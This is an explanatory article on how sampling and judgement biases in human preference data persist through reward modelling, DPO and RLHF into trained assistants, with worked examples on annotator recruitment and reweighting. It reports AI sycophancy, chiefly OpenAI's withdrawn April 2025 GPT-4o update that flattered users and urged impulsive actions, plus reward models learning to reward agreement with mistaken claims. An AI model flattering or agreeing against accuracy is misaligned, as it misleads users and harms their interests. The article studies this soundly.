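# How sampling and statistical biases in human preference data persist in trained AI models

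## How preference data train a model and what counts as a bias in them

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Companies that build AI assistants, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use these data to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on human judgment because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most of what people ask an assistant, but most people can say which of two answers is better.

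Annotators are the people who make these choices, whether they are paid by a company or are ordinary users clicking on the answer they like. A model trained on their choices learns whatever patterns the choices share, including unintended ones. Annotators may differ from the people who later use the model, and they may tend to pick the longer of two answers whether or not it is more accurate. The choices alone don't distinguish such a tendency from a real difference in quality. How much of the tendency reaches users depends on how the choices are processed and used in training.

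### One round of training

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 language model, is a well-documented early case of training on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the whole training process, with numbers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Later methods still use most of its steps in some form.

Annotators first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced the reference model, which is the starting point for preference training. The later steps should keep the model from moving too far from it. The team then gathered about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons. Most came from customers who had entered them in OpenAI's online Playground, with a limit of 200 per customer, and annotators wrote the rest. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

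For each prompt, the model wrote several candidate answers. About 40 contractors, hired by OpenAI through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, ranked four to nine candidates at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a modest number of rankings produces many comparisons. Two annotators looking at the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. They judged the answers only relative to one another. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct, since every candidate may be wrong and the annotator still has to choose one.

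The team next trained a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This step used no human labels, because the reward model applied the pattern in the contractors' earlier choices to answers they had never compared.

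The method worked well by OpenAI's standard. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and even a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters was preferred to it. But these annotators were largely the same contractors whose choices had trained the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences "of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

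### From choices to scores

To get from "A beat B" to a number for each answer, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer leaves these probabilities the same.

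Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer two points below, which leads to a larger correction.

Suppose annotators see the same kind of pair many times and a share p of them choose A. The average loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p, which corresponds to a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)). A reward model with enough data and flexibility therefore reproduces the share of choices in the data, whatever caused it. According to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, that share reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface. A separate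 problem is whether a single score per answer can represent people who disagree with one another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) addresses this by examining what the fitted scores mean when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails.

### From scores to a trained model

If training simply pushed for the highest score, the assistant would soon produce odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only reliable for answers resembling those it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The assistant maximises

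average reward − (1/η) × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The optimisation strength η sets how hard training pushes towards high reward: the larger η, the cheaper it is to depart from the reference model. (Many papers write the penalty's weight as β, in which case η = 1/β.)

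This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out together with its derivation:

trained model ∝ reference model × exp(η × reward)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when η is 1, and by a factor of about 150 when η is 5. Any skew in the reward changes the probabilities in the same way as real quality, because both are part of the exponent. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Real training only approximates this result, since it runs for a limited time on a limited set of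 prompts, but the formula shows the direction in which training shifts the probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and found that it equals (1/η) × log(trained model / reference model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so that term cancels. DPO can therefore replace the scores with the model's own probabilities and train it directly on the pairs. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from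 Human Feedback*, reports that later comparisons put DPO slightly behind, but that developers still use it widely because it is much simpler. With DPO, any skew in the choices goes directly into the assistant, and there is no separate reward model to examine before the assistant is trained.

Best-of-N does not change the assistant's weights. The assistant writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising N has much the same effect as raising η, because the reward model has more answers to choose from. A bias in the reward model affects what users see only while the reward model is selecting the answers. But if the developer then trains the assistant on the winning answers, the effects of that selection become part of the assistant's weights. This method is called rejection sampling, and Lambert reports that it usually uses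 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

### Where human choices stand in 2026

In the later stages of training, developers now use other signals alongside human preferences. These include rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described training on these rewards, or on answers graded against a written list of criteria, as a standard stage. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from the single sequence of steps used to train InstructGPT to recipes in which a company trains many specialist models and merges them into one. AI feedback, in which a language model chooses between answers in place of a person, has also become routine, largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a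 human judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent.

Developers still use preference data to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that uses automatic verifiers for checkable tasks and a reward model trained on preference pairs for the others. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on checkable tasks first, then used RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and Google (2026) lists human-preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study partly from Anthropic, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role". The leading companies have not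 disclosed how they balance human and AI preferences.

Developers also reuse existing preference data and reward models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, using two collections of human comparisons, HelpSteer3 and part of the votes from the public comparison site Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same collections a few months later. *Rufus-Air* (2026) involved no new annotation; its developers downloaded an open reward model and trained against it. Reuse saves money, but a skew in one dataset or reward model can then turn up in assistants whose developers never worked with annotators. Developers evidently expect at least one such skew, since the recipes for *Step 3.5 Flash*, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Rufus-Air* all include some correction for answer length.

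### Sampling bias, judgement bias and sampling error

A set of preferences can deviate in three ways from what the developer wanted to know, and the remedies differ.

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the people, prompts or answers in the data and those the model should serve. All three parts of the InstructGPT data could have this bias. The annotators were contractors who had passed a screening test, the prompts came from people who used a developer's test page in English, and the candidate answers came from OpenAI's own models. To check the annotators' influence, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth, so the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular individuals. But the test gives little evidence about sampling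 bias, because all five groups came from the same hiring process and users may differ from the whole pool. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses the question "whose human feedback?" to raise this objection.

Judgement bias is a systematic tendency of annotators to favour something other than what they were asked to judge. For example, an annotator asked to pick the more accurate answer may pick the longer one, or the one that agrees with them. Length and agreement are examples of attributes, the features of an answer whose influence is in question. Lambert adds a less obvious attribute, the opening words, which can affect the choice far more than the rest of the answer does. Averaging across annotators partly cancels biases that run in different directions, but it does not remove the part common to all annotators, called the shared bias, however many people are asked.

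Whether a tendency counts as a judgement bias depends on what the judgement was for. Sharma and colleagues studied feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or leading the user to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Those ratings are not mistaken if the button is meant to record satisfaction in the moment, but they are biased if the developer treats them as a sign of lasting benefit. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their finding exposes a weakness of short-term feedback or a robust human wish to defer.

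Sampling error is the random deviation that comes from asking a limited number of people a limited number of times. It has no consistent direction and shrinks as data accumulate. For a share p estimated from n independent judgements, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this deviation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so quadrupling the data halves it. Judgements are often not fully independent. The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers all reflect one person's reading of one prompt, and when OpenAI's team shuffled such pairs into the training data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

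Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI judgements are low-noise and high-bias. This is plausible for single judgements, since two careful annotators disagree on a quarter of all pairs. It is less reliable for a whole dataset, because collecting more judgements averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

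### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assistant's users fall into two groups of equal size, X and Y. An annotator sees two answers with the same content, one in bullet points and one in prose. Two answers that differ in one attribute and are otherwise as alike as possible are called a counterfactual pair. Group X prefers the bulleted answer 70% of the time, and group Y prefers it 20% of the time. Across all users, bullets win 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% of comparisons, so prose is slightly more popular.

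The company recruits its annotators where group X is easier to find, so 80% of them belong to that group. In the data, annotators prefer bullets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of the time. Every annotator reported an honest preference, so the 15-point difference between 45% and 60% is entirely sampling bias. The company could correct it by reweighting the answers if it had recorded each annotator's group.

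With 100 judgements the standard error is about 5 points and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so an analyst might still hesitate to say that people like bullets. With 10,000 judgements the standard error is 0.5 points and the interval runs from 59% to 61%, which removes that hesitation even though the estimate is still 15 points above the true 45%. The gap grows from three standard errors to thirty because more data from the same source shrink the standard error without correcting the bias.

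The reward model learns this percentage as a score gap. From 60%, it learns a gap of log(0.60/0.40) = +0.41 in favour of bullets, but the right value for these users would be log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. Because the sign is wrong, the reward model gives the higher score to the format that most users like less.

### Four stages at which a bias can persist

A bias persists if it survives a step that might have removed or weakened it, and there are four such steps. In reward fitting, the preference for bullets persists if the reward model gives bulleted answers higher scores, as it does in the example. During optimisation, it persists if training against those scores makes the assistant write more bullets than its users want. How many more depends on η, and an assistant that has changed little from the reference model can show little of the bias even when it is clear in the reward model.

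The third stage is further training. A company may go on to teach the assistant mathematics, programming or a new set of preferences, and the habit may fade or stay. Some training recipes give it little chance to fade. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, the only step NVIDIA lists after RLHF trains a small add-on for predicting several tokens at once and freezes all the other weights. The last stage is deliberate correction, once someone has noticed the bullets. The bias persists if the correction misses part of it, or if the assistant stops using bullets but the same preference leads it to use headings and bold type instead.

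## Choosing annotators and collecting their judgements

In the worked example, the 15-point error arose before anyone trained a reward model, when the company recruited four annotators from group X for every one from group Y. When developers collect preference data, they choose whom to ask, which prompts to ask about, whether people judge answers to their own prompts, and what to record about each judgement. The record matters most later, because without it nobody can measure or repair a skew caused by the other choices.

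### Whom to recruit

The early preference datasets came from small groups of paid workers. OpenAI hired and trained its own labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to write summaries people liked. The 21 labellers who answered an optional demographic survey varied in nationality and age but were "more likely to be White and American". OpenAI also sent a demographic survey and a satisfaction questionnaire to the InstructGPT contractors, a workforce of about 40. Ouyang and colleagues report 19 replies to the satisfaction questionnaire. Both demographic surveys were anonymous, so nobody can connect a worker's background with their choices.

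*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the people who rated Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue assistant, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. About 81% were White and 61% were between 25 and 44 years old. Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which researchers still use widely, came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies. OpenAssistant, an open dataset from 2023, relied on volunteers, and people who volunteer to train a chatbot probably differ from people who only use one.

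None of these groups resembles the general public. This biases the data only if the annotators choose differently from the people who will use the model, and the early datasets recorded too little about the annotators to show whether they did.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas, because otherwise people from the countries with the most active Prolific workers would have filled most of the places. Participants described their background and how they would like an AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 models and rated the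 answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to the profile of the person who gave it, which the earlier datasets did not offer.

PRISM's participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English and do paid online studies. Even the two census-matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures. The models were instructed to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the data provide little evidence about longer ones.

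The ratings show that the choice of participants can change which model ranks highest. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the whole sample, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably sampling error, since Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random groups of 100 people were quite unstable. They therefore ran a simulation in which many small groups each picked their favourite model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups of 100 Americans. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans appeared to pick models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white participants less well. Choosing among finished models is a much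 coarser decision than training one, so these simulations show that recruitment can matter, but not how much a recruitment skew affects a trained model.

Recruitment would matter even more if annotators' opinions could enter a model through conversations on unrelated subjects. Researchers at Anthropic found something like this between models: a model with a hidden preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. A small experiment with PRISM data tested for a similar effect from human choices. It used DPO to train separate copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the choices of participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 pairs per country. All the pairs came from conversations in which participants were not instructed to discuss values or controversies. On questions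 from international opinion surveys, no model matched its own country reliably better than it matched the others. The American and British models differed slightly in style, for example in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier correctly identified which of the two had written a text only 52.7% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed a weak effect because the model was so small and there were so few pairs.

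Some researchers simulate annotators with a language model instead of recruiting people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years, talked to four models and ranked them. The team then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and had it rank the same conversations. Across all participants, the simulated rankings were close to the real ones, though they swapped the top two models. They were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, while people's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated annotators may therefore be good enough to compare models overall, but they are a poor way to find out how people differ.

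### What companies disclose

The largest developers now get most of their human preference data from professional workforces, usually through specialised vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract, in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches. A contract worth about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The first batches are partly for working out what the buyer wants, and the buyer usually discards more from these batches than from later ones. This process probably improves quality, but it also lets the developer's taste influence which judgements are kept and how annotators make later ones.

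Developers publish little of this. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to examine the published documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The documents mostly described the form of the task, such as whether annotators compared or edited answers. They contained much less about how the companies had selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data, and the more recent documents were less open than the early ones. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. Vendor contracts often prohibit publication by default. The largest recent release is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

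Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the annotators behind a commercial assistant resemble its users. Most of what researchers know about annotator bias comes from a few public datasets, several of them old, and commercial data could be more or less biased.

### Users as annotators

A popular assistant's users are also a far larger pool of possible annotators. They need no payment, ask questions they care about, and come from wherever people use the product. Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer rather than comparing two, so it isn't strictly preference data, but developers can use it as a reward in much the same way.

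The people who click are a self-selected sample. Suppose groups X and Y from the worked example use the assistant equally, but members of X click four times as often. Then 80% of the votes come from group X, and the company gets the same skew it got from badly recruited annotators. Whether people click can also depend on how they feel about the answer. If half of all users like an answer and half dislike it, but 4% of the pleased users click and 2% of the displeased ones do, then two-thirds of the votes are thumbs-up. If the company knew each voter's group, it could correct for the imbalance between X and Y, but it still wouldn't know what the users who didn't vote thought.

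In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a new version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on such votes. GPT-4o was then widely used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the problem, and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

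OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, so adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of the others. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

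This is good evidence that user votes can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model, but it does not show how much they contributed here. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that left out only the votes. Sharma and colleagues' findings on thumbs-up ratings from Claude's users make the explanation more plausible, since they concern another company's assistant.

OpenAI's tests before the launch failed for a related reason. The company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were much the same kind of evidence as the votes used in the reward, so a model that had learned to please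 people in the moment was likely to do well on both.

### Which prompts to use

The prompts are also a sample, and they can affect the result as much as the people do. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own topics but asked them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Zephyr-7b did very well in the controversial conversations and much less well in the open ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models also ranked considerably lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where people ask more often about programming and other practical tasks. Differences in participants and incentives may also have contributed to this gap.

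When annotators write their own prompts, recruiting different people also produces different prompts. Older PRISM participants talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary participants talked more about gender. Still, most clusters of similar prompts came from a demographically mixed set of people. Some disagreements persisted even when the prompt was the same. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and they rated the answers differently. To separate differences in taste from differences in topic, a developer can give all groups a common set of prompts as well as their own.

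Prompts can also produce a bias that no annotator has. Suppose 90% of the claims that users make in their prompts are correct, and annotators always choose the more accurate answer. Answers that agree with the user will then win 90% of the comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other doesn't. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will fit these comparisons best by giving agreement a bonus of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, and it will apply the same bonus when the user is wrong. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn of this possibility and recommend that developers check how many of the claims in their data are valid and rebalance the data before training.

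### Who judges the answers to whose prompts

Annotators who write their own prompts may also judge the answers differently from other people. Lambert lists this as an open question and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it. A prompt often contains its writer's opinion, plan or piece of writing, so the writer has more reason than an outsider to welcome praise and mind criticism. If prompt writers favour agreement more than outsiders would, a model trained on their choices is likely to become more agreeable.

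Letting people judge answers to their own prompts still has advantages. They know what they meant and whether the answer solved their problem, while an outsider has to guess. Separating writing from judging is also awkward in longer conversations, because the next message depends on the chosen answer, so the writer would have to wait for someone else to choose it.

The conjecture remains untested. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to outsiders, and compare how often each group chose the answer that agreed with the prompt's writer. The nearest evidence comes from comparing datasets that also differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user, in almost 42,000 examples where the user had made a claim. They then took the share of comparisons in which the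 preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Crowdworkers playing the part of a user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

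The overall figures give the conjecture little support, since the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena users did. The last column, which covers mistaken moral and personal claims, fits the conjecture better. Arena users favoured agreement with these claims far more than the crowdworkers did, and these are the claims where a user with a real question has the most at stake. But the three projects also used different models, instructions and mixtures of claims, any of which could explain the gap.

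In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the PRISM ratings, which people had given to answers to their own prompts. An AI grader scored the trained versions 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the versions without this training. Among the returning participants, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, after allowing for length and three other traits. There was no matching model trained on ratings from people who had not written the prompts, so it is unknown whether having people rate answers to their own prompts made any difference.

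### What to record about each judgement

Many public datasets contain little more than the prompt, the two answers and the winner. To look for a bias later, a developer also needs to know who the annotator was, what group they belong to, whether they wrote the prompt, which answer appeared first, when they judged and which instructions they were given. The strength of the preference is also useful. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early interface had eight points and no tie, so annotators had to choose even when they thought the answers were equal. Developers commonly reduce either scale to a winner and a loser before training, which removes the distinction between reluctant and confident choices.

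The record should include the instructions given to annotators, because they affect what annotators assume about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In an experiment, the team changed participants' preferences by first changing what they believed about the system's abilities. The theory deals with agents that move through an environment, and the effect may be smaller for written answers. But an annotator could easily prefer precise medical advice to cautious advice because they assume the model gets the details right.

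Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices as a check on quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this works. Fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of answers and then justified their choices. In four cases per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and said they had selected it. People failed to object in 91% of these cases, and many praised the answer they had turned down. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the annotator made. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after them. Such errors are hard to find afterwards. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a dataset at random, the accuracy of the resulting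 reward model fell by only 0.9 points.

#### Asking the same question twice

A more direct check is to show annotators some of the same pairs again. People with a settled preference will usually repeat their choice, while people who choose at random will repeat it half the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to find very erratic annotators but not to rank the others, because even with 20, the standard error for someone who truly repeats 80% of their choices is about 9 percentage points.

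Consistency is also a limited test of quality, because repeated questions measure how noisy the judgements are, and biased judgements can be consistent. Annotators who always pick the longer answer will pass, and so will those who misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Some of this variation may reflect how hard it is to place a slider in the same position twice. They found larger differences in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, 16.7% of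 the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

The team then tested how removing the less consistent annotators would change the results. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. The less an annotator's ratings varied within themes, compared with a random draw of the same person's ratings, the more consistent they considered that annotator. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale.

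Their detailed results suggest that filtering has a smaller effect than these two figures imply. The 13.2 points are the difference in average rating between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. For the labels, the team repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts, 28 out of 150. Removing the less consistent annotators would change 17 labels, or about 11%.

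Even the smaller figures are large enough to matter, but filtering out inconsistent annotators would introduce a sampling bias of its own in these data. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating, so a filtered panel would be stricter than the group the developer recruited. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the leniency of the less consistent annotators as a distortion that comes with unstable judgement. But it could also result from how they measure consistency, because an annotator who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful counts as consistent, while one who separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones shows more variation and can count as inconsistent.

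Filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove a point of view, but a table of ages and nationalities would not reveal the loss, because annotators' backgrounds hardly predicted inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Developers who filter can reduce the risk of losing that view by measuring consistency on exact repeats and checking whether the people removed chose differently from the others on the remaining questions.

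#### The annotator's state

The same person may also judge differently under different conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing material or stressful work could shift what annotators prefer, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose rested annotators choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If half of the judgements come from strained annotators, the more comforting answer will be chosen 60% of the time in the data. The bias would be shared, because anyone the vendor hired for the same shifts would work under the same strain.

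This is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present five predictions and a pilot study plan, but no measurements of annotators. They point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, which may differ a good deal from choosing between ordinary answers. Vendors could test the idea cheaply by recording breaks, time on the task and what an annotator had seen beforehand, and by placing some of the repeated questions early in a shift and others late.

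### Reweighting the sample

If the company in the worked example recorded each annotator's group, it can repair the recruitment error without collecting anything new. It gives each judgement a weight equal to the group's share of users divided by the group's share of the data:

- group X: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- group Y: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The weighted share of choices for bullets is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 70% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 35% + 10% = 45%, which is the correct figure for the users. To train the reward model, the company multiplies each pair's loss by the corresponding weight, 0.625 or 2.5. The fitted score gap changes from +0.41 to −0.20, so prose now gets the higher score.

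The correction costs precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on the relatively few judgements from group Y. Survey statisticians approximate this cost with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted judgements that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 judgements, the weights add up to 8,000 × 0.625 + 2,000 × 2.5 = 10,000, and their squares add up to 15,625. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 15,625 = 6,400. The standard error rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 points, a small increase compared with the 15-point error that weighting removes. The increase gets larger quickly as a group's share of the judgements shrinks. If only 1% of the judgements came from group Y, each would need a weight of 50, and the 10,000 judgements would carry about as much information as 400.

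Reweighting fails if the company did not record which group each annotator belongs to, or recorded this only in an anonymous survey, as OpenAI did. The company must also know what share of its users each group makes up, which may be hard to find out if users never state their age or nationality.

Weighting also fails if a group is missing altogether. Every participant in PRISM speaks English, so no weight can bring in the views of people who don't. A milder version of the problem arises when the recruited members of a group are not typical of it. If the annotators from group Y all do online studies for a living and most of group Y does not, giving them a weight of 2.5 also magnifies the ways they differ from the rest of the group.

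Reweighting does not correct a bias that all groups share. Suppose the interface always shows the bulleted answer first, and this raises its share by 10 points in both groups, to 80% in group X and 30% in group Y. Bullets then win 70% of the time in the raw data. Reweighting lowers this to 55%, which is still 10 points too high, so bullets win when they would lose without the order effect. The company could find this error only by varying the order of the answers and recording which one came first.

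## Generating the answers to be compared

Even if the company in the worked example replaced its annotators with a group that matched its users exactly, it would still have to decide which answers to show them. Two problems can arise at this step that better recruitment can't fix. The first is poor coverage. If no annotator sees a certain kind of answer, the data can't include a preference for it. The second is confounding. If the better answers also tend to contain bullet points, the company can't tell from a choice whether the annotator preferred the quality or the bullets.

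Developers usually get candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. It generates each answer independently of the others. If it is much more likely to produce one kind of answer, the candidates will probably all be of that kind and differ only in wording.

### Preferences that the data cannot record

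*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for some feature only if the answers within its pairs differ in that feature. For example, some people who tell an assistant they are struggling with a loss would welcome an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both answers in every pair are secular, the annotators' choices contain no information about which kind they prefer.

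This gap in coverage tends to preserve the patterns a model had before preference training. Without evidence that people prefer either kind of answer, the reward model isn't trained to score them differently, though it may carry over a preference from other comparisons. When two kinds of answer have equal rewards, preference training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference model. A model that gave secular answers 96% of the time would then continue to do so, even if half of its users would have chosen something else.

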